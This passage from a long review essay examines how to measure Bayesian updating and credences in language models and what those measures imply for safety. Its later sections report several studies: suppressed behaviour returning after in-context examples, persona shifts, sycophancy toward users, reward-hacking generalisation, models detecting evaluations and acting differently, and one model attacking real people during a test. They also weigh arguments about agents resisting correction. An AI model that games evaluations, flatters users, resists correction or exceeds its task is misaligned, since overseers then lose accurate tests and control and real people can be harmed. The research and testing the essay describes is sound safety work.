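| b's before a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
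| a's before b's | As many a's as b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Round brackets pair and nest | Square brackets pair and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Round brackets pair | Square brackets pair | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

Transformers did much better than guessing on four of the six languages. Their failures on the first two are weak evidence of how they handle new prompts, because they also did badly on ordinary prompts in those languages, where they had to tell odd numbers from even ones. The third language gives a cleaner comparison, since accuracy fell from 100% on ordinary prompts to 66% on impossible ones. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracies and count only completions that end.

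Training data alone don't determine these completions. For example, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on only two inputs, 0 and 1. All the networks learned the right answers for those inputs, but their outputs differed from one another on inputs between 0 and 1.

Mészáros and colleagues propose that an ideal model would complete an impossible prompt according to the simplest explanation of its training data. They give each explanation a prior that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Consistent with this, their transformer first learned that a's come before b's, and only later that the numbers must match. But the length of the shortest program can't be computed in general, a problem shared by Chollet's measure of intelligence. Without an agreed substitute, a theorist could decide which rule was simpler after seeing the completions, so the theory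 is open to the same objection as any prior chosen after the fact.

Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain such behaviour. That restriction matters because a network's inductive biases also favour some completions over others, and one could count them as part of its prior. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, suggests instead that transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting the training mixture. The accuracy figures are compatible with both views.

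### What carries over to large models

The numbers from these experiments can't be applied to large language models. Nobody can count the tasks in a large model's pretraining data, so we can't tell whether the model is above a task-diversity threshold or calculate what a memorising predictor would answer. Yadlowsky and colleagues add that in natural language it is unclear what a family of tasks is, or what combining two of them means.

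Feder and Urbanke predict that a language model's wrong assumptions should continue to hurt its predictions on text outside its training family, however long the prompt is. They expect the comparison with Bayes to fail if the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable source, and web text may well not meet that condition. Web text also contains so many kinds of pattern that a large model probably assigns a prior of exactly zero to few tasks.

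Suppose a large model learns to file emails by whether the digits of the order number add up to more than 20. Its prior may already have covered such rules, perhaps from computer code, or the model may not be an exact Bayesian learner. We can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

Plotting log loss against the number of examples is more informative. A low prior should delay learning, a zero prior should leave the loss permanently too high, and a lucky average should give good early predictions that then get worse. These signs are not conclusive, because a model that underweights older examples will also stop improving.

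Testers can also try to control the prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) says a major challenge is the lack of knowledge of, and control over, what an in-context learner is inferring. It trains a transformer to infer the prior from several related datasets placed in the context before the target task.

Fine-tuning is another option, and it can work in a model with 9 billion parameters, as the flight recommendation task shows. The Bayesian program's prior includes only simulated users who choose consistently, so users who sometimes choose at random lie outside it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the Bayesian-trained model agreed with the program about as often when one of a user's choices was random as when none were, but significantly less often when three were. The program is less certain when three choices are random, which makes agreement harder. Fine-tuning also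 sets the prior only for the task it covers, and the model's assumptions about other tasks still come from pretraining.

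## Reading a belief out of a large model

Every measure of updating starts from a probability. A tester can get one from a language model by reading the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, asking it to state the probability, training a probe to estimate its belief from its activations, or inferring the belief from its choices. As an example of the last method, suppose a ticket pays £1 if a coin lands heads. A model that buys the ticket at £0.65 but not at £0.75 acts as if the chance of heads is between 65% and 75%.

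| Source | What the tester needs | What distorts it | Closed commercial models | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for each possible answer | Best guesses, wording, answer letters, competing phrasings | Only if the service returns them; otherwise rough estimates from repeated answers | Only by averaging over many runs |
| Stated numbers | Text | Wording, rounding, habits from fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, but the number may come from a calculation |
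| Probes | Activations, and usually examples with known answers | The probe may find information that the model doesn't use | Not for outsiders | Possible in open models |
| Choices | Text from many decisions | The model's preferences, answer letters | Yes | Yes |

Estimates from repeated answers are imprecise near 0% and 100%. If a model gives the same answer 30 times out of 30, its probability for that answer could still plausibly be as low as 90%. On the log-odds scale used by the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the plausible range is 2.2 to infinity.

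Reasoning makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose a model reasons about a coin ten times and concludes "heads" seven times and "tails" three times. At the end of each run, the model may assign a probability of nearly 100% to the answer it has just argued for, so the 70% for heads appears only in the average over runs.

### A credence or a best guess

Even a tester who can read token probabilities exactly may misinterpret them. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model's credence in heads is 0.7, and a user asks it to predict the next flip. Always answering "heads" would be right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). To maximise its accuracy, the model should therefore give "heads" a probability near 1, although its credence is 0.7.

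Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, trace the problem to training. Pretraining teaches a model to match how often each continuation occurs in text. Later training rewards single responses, and the expected reward is highest when all the probability goes to the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If that model's answer probabilities equalled its credences, the ideal result of such training is:

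answer odds = credence odds × exp(difference in expected reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, a credence of 70% becomes an answer probability of 99%, and a credence of 55% becomes 77%. A tester who read these answer probabilities as credences would conclude that the model was severely overconfident, even if its credences were exactly right.

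Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers often make a category error when they check fine-tuned models' answer probabilities against the frequency of events. The warning is fair, but such probabilities can still be informative. In the example, they rise with the credence, so they show the direction of an update even when they exaggerate its size. Imran and colleagues reduced the problem by testing models that had not been fine-tuned and using sentences that didn't ask for a prediction.

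This ambiguity affects the coin test in BayesBench, where Samanta and colleagues asked for the next flip as a single letter. The larger models that overshot the exact posterior may have updated too strongly on the flips, or they may have updated correctly and answered with the more likely letter.

To decide between these explanations, a tester could show the model no flips, tell it that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and ask the same question with the same letters. The model would then have no rate to infer. If it gave heads a probability of about 70%, its answers would reflect its credence, and the overshooting after real flips would be an error in updating. If it gave heads nearly 100%, the question alone could produce the overshooting.

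Using several stated rates would be better still. If the model's answer probability is 90% both when the prompt states a rate of 60% and when it shows a run of flips that warrants 60%, the model has probably learned the right amount from the flips. One of Samanta and colleagues' prompts describes a fair coin, but it can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict 50% for a fair coin.

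The control works only if the model uses the stated rate, and the rate had little effect on the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. The tester should therefore also ask for the chance of heads as a percentage. Wagner and Abend prefer stated numbers in general, because the accurate answer to a request for a probability is one's credence. They accept that the probabilities models give are often poorly calibrated, but think better training can fix this.

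### Wording, letters and phrasings

Small changes in wording can shift a probability. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to generate 0s and 1s at given rates. The results were closer to the requested rates when the prompt stated the probability of both digits instead of only one, but all four wordings tested left a noticeable bias. Ordinary text also has biases. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

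Models may also favour an answer for its letter or position. Sobotka and colleagues found that models playing a game with two moves favoured the one labelled "A", even when it was not listed first. The usual remedy is to rotate the options through the labels and average the results. Suppose a model's credence in heads is 70%, and it adds 10 points to whatever is labelled "A". It gives heads 80% when "A" means heads and 60% when "A" means tails, so the average is 70%. With five options, a full rotation takes five queries, while testing every possible order takes 120.

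Samanta and colleagues proved that rotation removes the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability. That can't hold near the extremes, since a probability of 95% can't rise by 10 points. Suppose instead that the letter shifts the log odds up or down by 2. A credence of 90% then becomes 98.5% under one labelling and 55% under the other, which average to 77%. Averaging the log odds would recover the 90%.

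In the extreme case, a model that always answers "A" gets exactly 50% after rotation, whatever the flips were. Some of the small models in BayesBench stayed too close to 50%, and a preference for one letter could be part of the reason. Testers should therefore report the result of each rotation as well as the average.

When answers aren't restricted to fixed letters, several phrasings of one proposition share its probability. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model might give 40% to "heads", 20% to "the coin landed on heads", 30% to "tails" and 10% to other text. A tester who compares only the two single words gets 57% for heads (0.4 / 0.7). Including the longer phrasing raises this to 67% (0.6 / 0.9). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that the probabilities of the listed answers can add up to less than 1, because the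 rest belongs to other text. Grouping phrasings by meaning helps, but it is unclear where an answer like "probably heads" belongs.

Instruction tuning complicates this further, because a chat model treats a user's message and its own reply differently. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed the words "Next outcome:" either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. They got usable predictions from Llama 3.1 8B when the words ended the user's message, and from Qwen3-8B when they began the reply. Neither placement worked for two of the six models they ran themselves.

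### Same evidence, different readings

Li and colleagues also compared two sources directly, using the same evidence about a coin. They read the probability the model assigned to heads on the next toss, and asked it how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. They then measured how closely each followed the evidence, where 1 means it changed by the full amount and 0 means it did not change.

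After 64 flips, Llama 3.1 8B's next-outcome probability scored 0.74 and its stated estimate scored 0.02. When the prompt gave the coin's rate instead of flips, the next-outcome probability scored 0.01 and the stated estimate scored at least 0.5. A tester who used only the next-outcome probability would conclude that the model learns from flips and ignores statements, while one who used only the stated estimate would conclude the opposite. The gap was smaller in larger models and when the question asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimate scored 0.97 after 64 flips, the same as exact Bayesian updating.

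A single probability also doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both warrant a forecast of 50%. Another head should raise the first forecast to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues therefore added 16 new flips and measured how many new observations the old belief was worth:

weight = number of new flips × (effect of old evidence / effect of new evidence)

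For an exact Bayesian, 64 flips have a weight of 64, whether the prompt lists them or only gives the totals. In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight of the 64 flips ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them and from 9 to 151 when it gave totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Suppose half of the 64 flips were heads, and then 12 of 16 new flips are heads. The forecast should rise from 50% to 55%. With a weight of 9 it would rise to about 65%, and with a weight of 151 to only about 52%.

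The weight here also depends on the question. In the largest model, totals for 64 flips had a weight of 9 when the question was about the next 100 flips and 25 when it was about the next flip.

Li and colleagues suggest that models don't keep a count of the evidence behind a belief, but work it out again from the text each time. Results from three of the models support this explanation. When these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the totals, and the weight was between 58 and 67 for both lists and totals. Their answers followed the written totals even when those totals were wrong. A number stated after reasoning is therefore good evidence of what a model can calculate, but weaker evidence of any belief it had beforehand.

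Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show how easily its answer would change, so a test with new evidence is also needed. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some of these changes may be reasonable if the context shows other people agreeing on a different answer.

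### Beliefs during strategic games

Sobotka and colleagues' probes mostly recovered more accurate beliefs than the models stated, and the researchers also followed those beliefs over whole games. The models played repeated two-move games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify an impostor. Each game had a hidden fact to infer, such as the opponent's type or card, and the probes estimated it just before the model chose its move.

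The study scored each round with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Suppose one type of opponent plays move A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each A should double the odds of the first type, however long the game has lasted. In early rounds, updates to the probed beliefs were much closer to this standard than updates to the stated beliefs. Both sets of updates got worse as the games went on. The coefficient for probed beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of the other two games. In the repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

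The decline is more convincing than the early advantage. The "stated" beliefs in this comparison were the probabilities of answer tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. They may therefore reflect the model's best guess, like the answers about coins, which can switch from one option to another when the model's credence changes only a little.

Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the true answers with a form of log loss, which pushes a probe's output towards the best posterior available from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Similar probes trained on the raw facts of the game did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model must have done much of the inference. The probed belief influences the model's moves, but not strongly. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction a probe had found, play in the repeated games moved towards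 the expected strategy in only about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%.

### A hidden target that changes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model can maintain a secret choice. The model silently picked one of ten numbers or one of ten entities, such as animals, and another model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers asked the model which target it had picked, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the question never appeared in the main one.

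The table shows how often the reported target changed from one turn to the next, and how many games contained contradictory answers. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Numbers: target changed | Numbers: contradictions | Entities: target changed | Entities: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
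| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

GPT-4o and Claude gave consistent answers, but the target they reported kept changing. DeepSeek's target also changed, and it often contradicted itself. Reasoning did not reliably help, and on numbers it raised the rate at which DeepSeek changed its target to 54%.

Luo and colleagues obtained the reported target, which they call an internal belief, by asking a question rather than by examining activations. Claude named a different number after every turn. The simplest explanation is that it never settled on a number and chose one whenever someone asked. The targets stayed stable when the conversation contained them, which fits Li and colleagues' view that models work out their answers again from the text.

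The result is weaker evidence about credences, because a model can recover its belief about a coin from the flips in its context but has no such evidence for a secret choice. The experiment does show that consistent answers do not prove there is a stable state behind them. Training results also support this, since one method cut the rate of change in a small Qwen model from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction.

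### Does a model have a single credence?

Some philosophers doubt that any of these methods measures a credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that stated confidence, repeated answers and token probabilities may all fail to track a model's credences, even if it has them. Stated confidence is unreliable, and no known mechanism guarantees that repeated answers reflect a credence. Token probabilities apply to pieces of text, not to propositions as credences do. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same distinction but suggests that next-token probabilities can be tied to whole propositions.

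The experiments cast doubt on whether Llama 3.1 8B has a single credence about the coin, because its next-outcome probability and its stated estimate respond to opposite kinds of evidence. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that stated probabilities often conflict across separate conversations. There is less reason for this doubt with more capable models. Li and colleagues cite work by Smolin and Wilder (2026) in which a single hidden degree of belief predicts such models' outputs.

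One reply to the sceptic is that a measure of belief needs only to predict behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* turns this into two tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. First, once the stated probability is known, the model's choice should give no further information about the truth. If patients whom the model diagnoses as ill are ill more often than other patients with the same stated probability, the model has used information that the stated probability leaves out. Second, choices should shift consistently as the stated probability rises.

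The study applied both tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four medical tasks. The models estimated the chance of a condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the failures were often small. Knowing the model's choice reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction and one showed a clear violation.

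This is a good answer to the sceptic for practical purposes, as long as the tester limits the claim to the behaviour she has checked. A stated probability that predicts diagnoses may not predict what the same model does in a negotiation. If two sources disagree, she can report both and rely on the one that better predicts the behaviour she cares about. She should also take the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior from the same source, because a difference between sources could look like a failure to update.

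Even if a model's reported beliefs predict its behaviour in a test, this does not prove that the reports are truthful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and pass both tests.

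## What the measures say about safety-relevant behaviour

A bank that trains its assistant to be polite may want to know whether it will stay polite in a long conversation. If the conversation contains many rude replies, they serve as examples, so a model that learns well from examples in its prompt may become rude again.

### How suppressed behaviour returns

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how quickly this should happen. They assume that the model weighs two hypotheses, here that the assistant in this text is rude or that it is polite. After n rude replies, the probability that the next one is rude is:

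P(rude) = [ρ₁ × p₁^(Kn + 1) + ρ₀ × p₀^(Kn + 1)] / [ρ₁ × p₁^(Kn) + ρ₀ × p₀^(Kn)]

The rude and polite hypotheses have priors ρ₁ and ρ₀, and a rude reply has probability p₁ under the first and p₀ under the second. K is the weight given to each example, and K = 1 is a full Bayesian update.

Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₀ is 0.1 and K is 0.5. Each rude reply then multiplies the odds of the rude hypothesis by (0.9 / 0.1)^0.5, or 3. The table shows the probability that the next reply is rude under two priors.

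| Rude replies so far | Prior of 1% | Prior of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 46% | 11% |
| 8 | 89% | 42% |
| 12 | 90% | 89% |

Making the prior a hundred times smaller delays the change in behaviour by only about four examples. If safety training only lowers the prior, it can postpone a behaviour but can't remove it.

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers trained on artificial text like the text Xie and colleagues had used. The text came from five sources in equal amounts, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. When the researchers fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve, their own formula predicted the rest best, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative, a power law.

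Fine-tuning the transformers briefly on text from only one source lowered the priors of the other four sources but hardly changed what the models had learned about them. Larger models needed more of this training before their priors shifted. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed more of what the models had learned, and all the formulas then fitted worse.

The real models were seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included reasoning questions, undesirable personality traits and harmful requests. Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version started with lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but its posteriors still approached 100% with enough examples. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes a model's prior over tasks but leaves its knowledge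 of them intact.

The return of the behaviour is well supported because it appears in the raw probabilities, but the Bayesian explanation is less certain. On the real models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3%, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for three formulas with no Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues accept that they have not shown that language models are Bayesian. Their comparison before and after tuning covers only one model, from 2024. Their experiment with preferred and rejected texts also suggests that some training does more than lower a prior.

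### Sudden shifts in persona

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples and steering both change one belief, the model's credence that it should act as a certain persona. Examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior, so their effects on the log odds add up:

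log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, a is its effect per unit, b is the log odds without steering or examples, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and α describe how evidence builds up. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. A higher α gives later examples less weight.

Suppose b is −12, γ is 2, α is 0.5 and a is 4. Without steering, the persona has a probability of 2% after 16 examples, 12% after 25, 50% after 36 and 88% after 49. A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see almost no sign of the change. Steering with a strength of 1 moves the 50% point from 36 examples to 16, and a strength of −1 moves it to 64.

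Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples. The five main personas were one psychopathic, one Machiavellian, one narcissistic and two nihilistic. For each persona, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation between predicted and actual halfway points was 0.97.

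These results are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the researchers had already fitted those constants to other data on the same personas. The results therefore don't show that the formula can predict the shift for a new persona without first measuring part of its curve. The formula is also an ordinary S-shaped curve, which could fit well even if the model held no belief about a persona. The formula no longer fit when the steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect on at least one other model, phi-4-mini.

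### Personas from harmless facts

The examples in those experiments openly showed the unwanted trait. In 2026, other researchers tested whether harmless facts could have a similar effect. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 facts about Hitler's life, such as his taste in music, none of which identified him on its own.

Llama began to identify itself as Hitler after about six facts and did so almost every time after 15. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at about 90%. Both models' answers to unrelated questions got worse at the same time. Another model rated these answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings of Llama's answers fell from about 92 to 53 on five questions and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38, while its ratings of GPT-4.1's answers fell only to between 70 and 80.

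The effect did not appear with names of German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, even with up to 90 examples. The researchers suggest that a shift requires a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data. Unlike a famous person's biography, a list of dishes does not point to such a persona.

Fine-tuning can have an effect where examples in a prompt do not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a model trained to give birds their 19th-century names began to behave like a 19th-century person in other ways, for example by saying that a woman's place is in the home. If prompts and fine-tuning both add evidence to the same belief, putting the bird names in a prompt should have had at least some effect, but it had none. The prompt may have contained too few names, or the two methods may work differently.

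Another result fits the Bayesian account better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then added contrary examples to its prompt in which the assistant described itself as an AI. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without these examples, and adding them undid 68% of the damage to its answers. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time without them, and adding them undid only 14% of the damage. In log odds, 99% is about five times as far from even odds as 71%, so it should take much more evidence to reverse.

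Llama sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone, and the researchers accept that personas induced by a prompt are largely role play. The model may simply have inferred what the user wanted. Harmful advice can still hurt the person who receives it even if the model is playing a role, but the results are then a poor guide to how the model behaves when nobody has set up a role.

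### Sycophancy and reasonable deference

A model that agrees with its user may be flattering them or learning from them. If a user who has met both sides says that a negotiation will succeed, a good reasoner should raise its estimate somewhat. *BASIL* separates the two by asking a model for the same probability three times, with the same evidence but with no opinion, a third person's opinion or the user's opinion. Its measure of sycophancy is the extra change when the opinion is the user's:

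user effect = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third person's opinion

The tasks were to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral and judge whether they were acceptable in a particular culture. The last column of the table shows where the user effect alone would move a belief of 50%.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | User effect | A belief of 50% becomes |
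|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every user effect was statistically significant. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift of 0.40 also occurs when the opinion comes from someone other than the user, so a tester who didn't make this comparison would attribute the whole shift to sycophancy.

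The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third person. This is reasonable for a stranger's moral dilemma but not for the user's own negotiation. *BASIL* acknowledges that the third person's opinion may also hint at what the user thinks. The measure would then miss some sycophancy.

*BASIL* also measures whether an opinion moves the model closer to the posterior that follows from its own prior and likelihoods. This measure is similar to the coherence measures in earlier sections but less suited to separating deference from flattery. The reference posterior leaves out the opinion, so a model that reasonably treated the opinion as evidence could score worse.

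Users' opinions increased the error when a model's estimate was too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The increase was inevitable because the analysis included only cases in which the opinion raised the estimate. The reduction shows that sycophancy can make a model more accurate by accident. For example, if the correct posterior is 70% and the model's estimate is 60%, an optimistic user's opinion may raise it to 68%.

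Training on Bayesian answers had mixed results. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers reduced its user effect from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model had partly replaced deference to the user with deference to anyone's opinion. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, the total shift with the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A developer who looked only at the user effect would overestimate the improvement.

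### Recognising a test

A model can infer from its context that it is being tested, just as it infers anything else. Suppose its prior probability of a test is 1%. It finds an oddly convenient password, which is 50 times as likely in a test as in real use, and the probability rises to 34%. If it then finds an independent clue that is ten times as likely in a test, the probability rises to 83%.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests that the British institute ran before models were released. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to a news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The model may not have believed it was being evaluated in all of those runs, and the figure doesn't show how often it considers the possibility in real use.

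*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real tasks. Mentions of evaluation in a model's reasoning were therefore a fairly good indicator of which setting it was in.

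Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test than in real tasks, by 10 to 37 percentage points, probably because they misjudged the test's purpose. The comparison with real tasks was only approximate. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, and in 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring a warning seem right. Telling the models that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their scores substantially in opposite directions.

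A newer model did react to a general statement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a single task. It may still be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because a line about measuring behaviour gives some indication of the test's purpose.

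### How better updating can distort a test

A simple model shows when recognising a test matters. Let t be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is being tested, and r the share of real tasks in which it believes this. Let s be its rate of bad behaviour when it believes it is being tested, and u its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings:

rate in tests − rate in real use = (t − r) × (s − u)

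Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 5% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 35% of the tasks it classifies as real. If it can't distinguish the two and classifies 30% of tasks as tests in both settings, its shortcut rate is 26% in both, so the test accurately measures its rate in real use. If it gets better at using clues to distinguish them, it might classify 90% of test tasks and 5% of real tasks as tests. Its shortcut rate is then 8% in the test and 33.5% in real use. The model has become slightly more harmful in real use, but the test makes it look much safer.

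Better updating increases t − r, so it makes tests less representative unless s and u are equal. A model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested has no gap, however good it is at spotting tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's published constitution asks for this consistency. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. An outside reader needs both to correct the test results.

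Making tests more realistic reduces t, but only for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It adds that models with better scores on Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to behave better in real use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even if its estimate of how often each one misbehaves is wrong.

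Bad updating is also dangerous, because a model may mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. More accurate beliefs might have prevented some of these attacks. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it correctly said that doing so would harm real people.

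### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the tests in earlier sections measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. Safety often depends more on propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked for a particular behaviour. The two need different evidence. One success in four attempts shows that a model can solve a puzzle, but 300 conversations without a harmful reply are still compatible with a rate of one in every 100 conversations.

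In Arora and colleagues' formula, p₁ is close to a measure of capability, since it describes how reliably the model shows a behaviour when it assigns a probability near 1 to that behaviour being wanted. The prior is closer to a measure of propensity, which safety training can make very low while the capability remains.

The distinction also applies to generalisation. A model trained to cheat on some tasks could learn to cheat on those tasks only, on everything that is graded, or to behave badly in general. All three fit the training data, and a capable model can probably represent all of them. Astral Codex Ten describes two experiments that turned out differently:

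- In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.
- In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in environments that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on harmful requests that had nothing to do with grading. It did comply with such requests when the prompt said that the work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

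Tests of whether a model can extend a rule to new cases would not have predicted this difference. A developer has to look for a behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks to learn how far it tends to spread. Some of these situations have to share a superficial feature with the training tasks, such as a visible grader, because a test of Qi's model that never mentioned grading would not have revealed the problem.

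### Coherent updating and expected utility

Some researchers worry that training models to update coherently could make them more dangerous as agents. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected value:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

P is the agent's credence and U is how much it values the outcome. If the agent valued the wrong things, it would pursue them consistently and might resist correction, because changing its goals would make its current ones less likely to be achieved. Coherent updating supplies P, so on this argument it provides one of the two components a dangerous agent needs.

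The other half is a set of coherent preferences, which updating does not supply. Suppose a model prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each switch to a flight it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up with its original flight and £3 less. This can happen even if its beliefs about the flights are accurate. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher value than B, B than C, and C than A.

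*BASIL* cites Leonard Savage's derivation of Bayesian reasoning from axioms about rational choice. An agent whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if it had coherent credences and a utility function. But the derivation starts from coherent choices, so it doesn't show that an agent with coherent credences must also choose coherently.

Even coherent preferences need not be dangerous, since an agent could value following its user's instructions or being easy to switch off. If utilities can apply to whole histories of behaviour, anything an agent does fits some utility function, just as any set of forecasts fits some prior. The argument therefore works only if the model also has stable preferences about the state of the world well beyond its current task.

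The experiments in earlier sections give the argument limited support. The model that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied acted more consistently on its beliefs after Bayesian training, but its task was to satisfy a user's flight preferences. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested often failed to act on beliefs they already had, so more accurate beliefs alone would not have made them good maximisers.

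The argument is more convincing as a warning about models that already have harmful goals. Such a model would benefit from better updating even if its preferences were not fully coherent, because it could judge more accurately when it was being watched. Developers who train for coherent beliefs should therefore test separately for cyclic preferences, goals that persist across tasks, and changes in behaviour when a model thinks it is unobserved.
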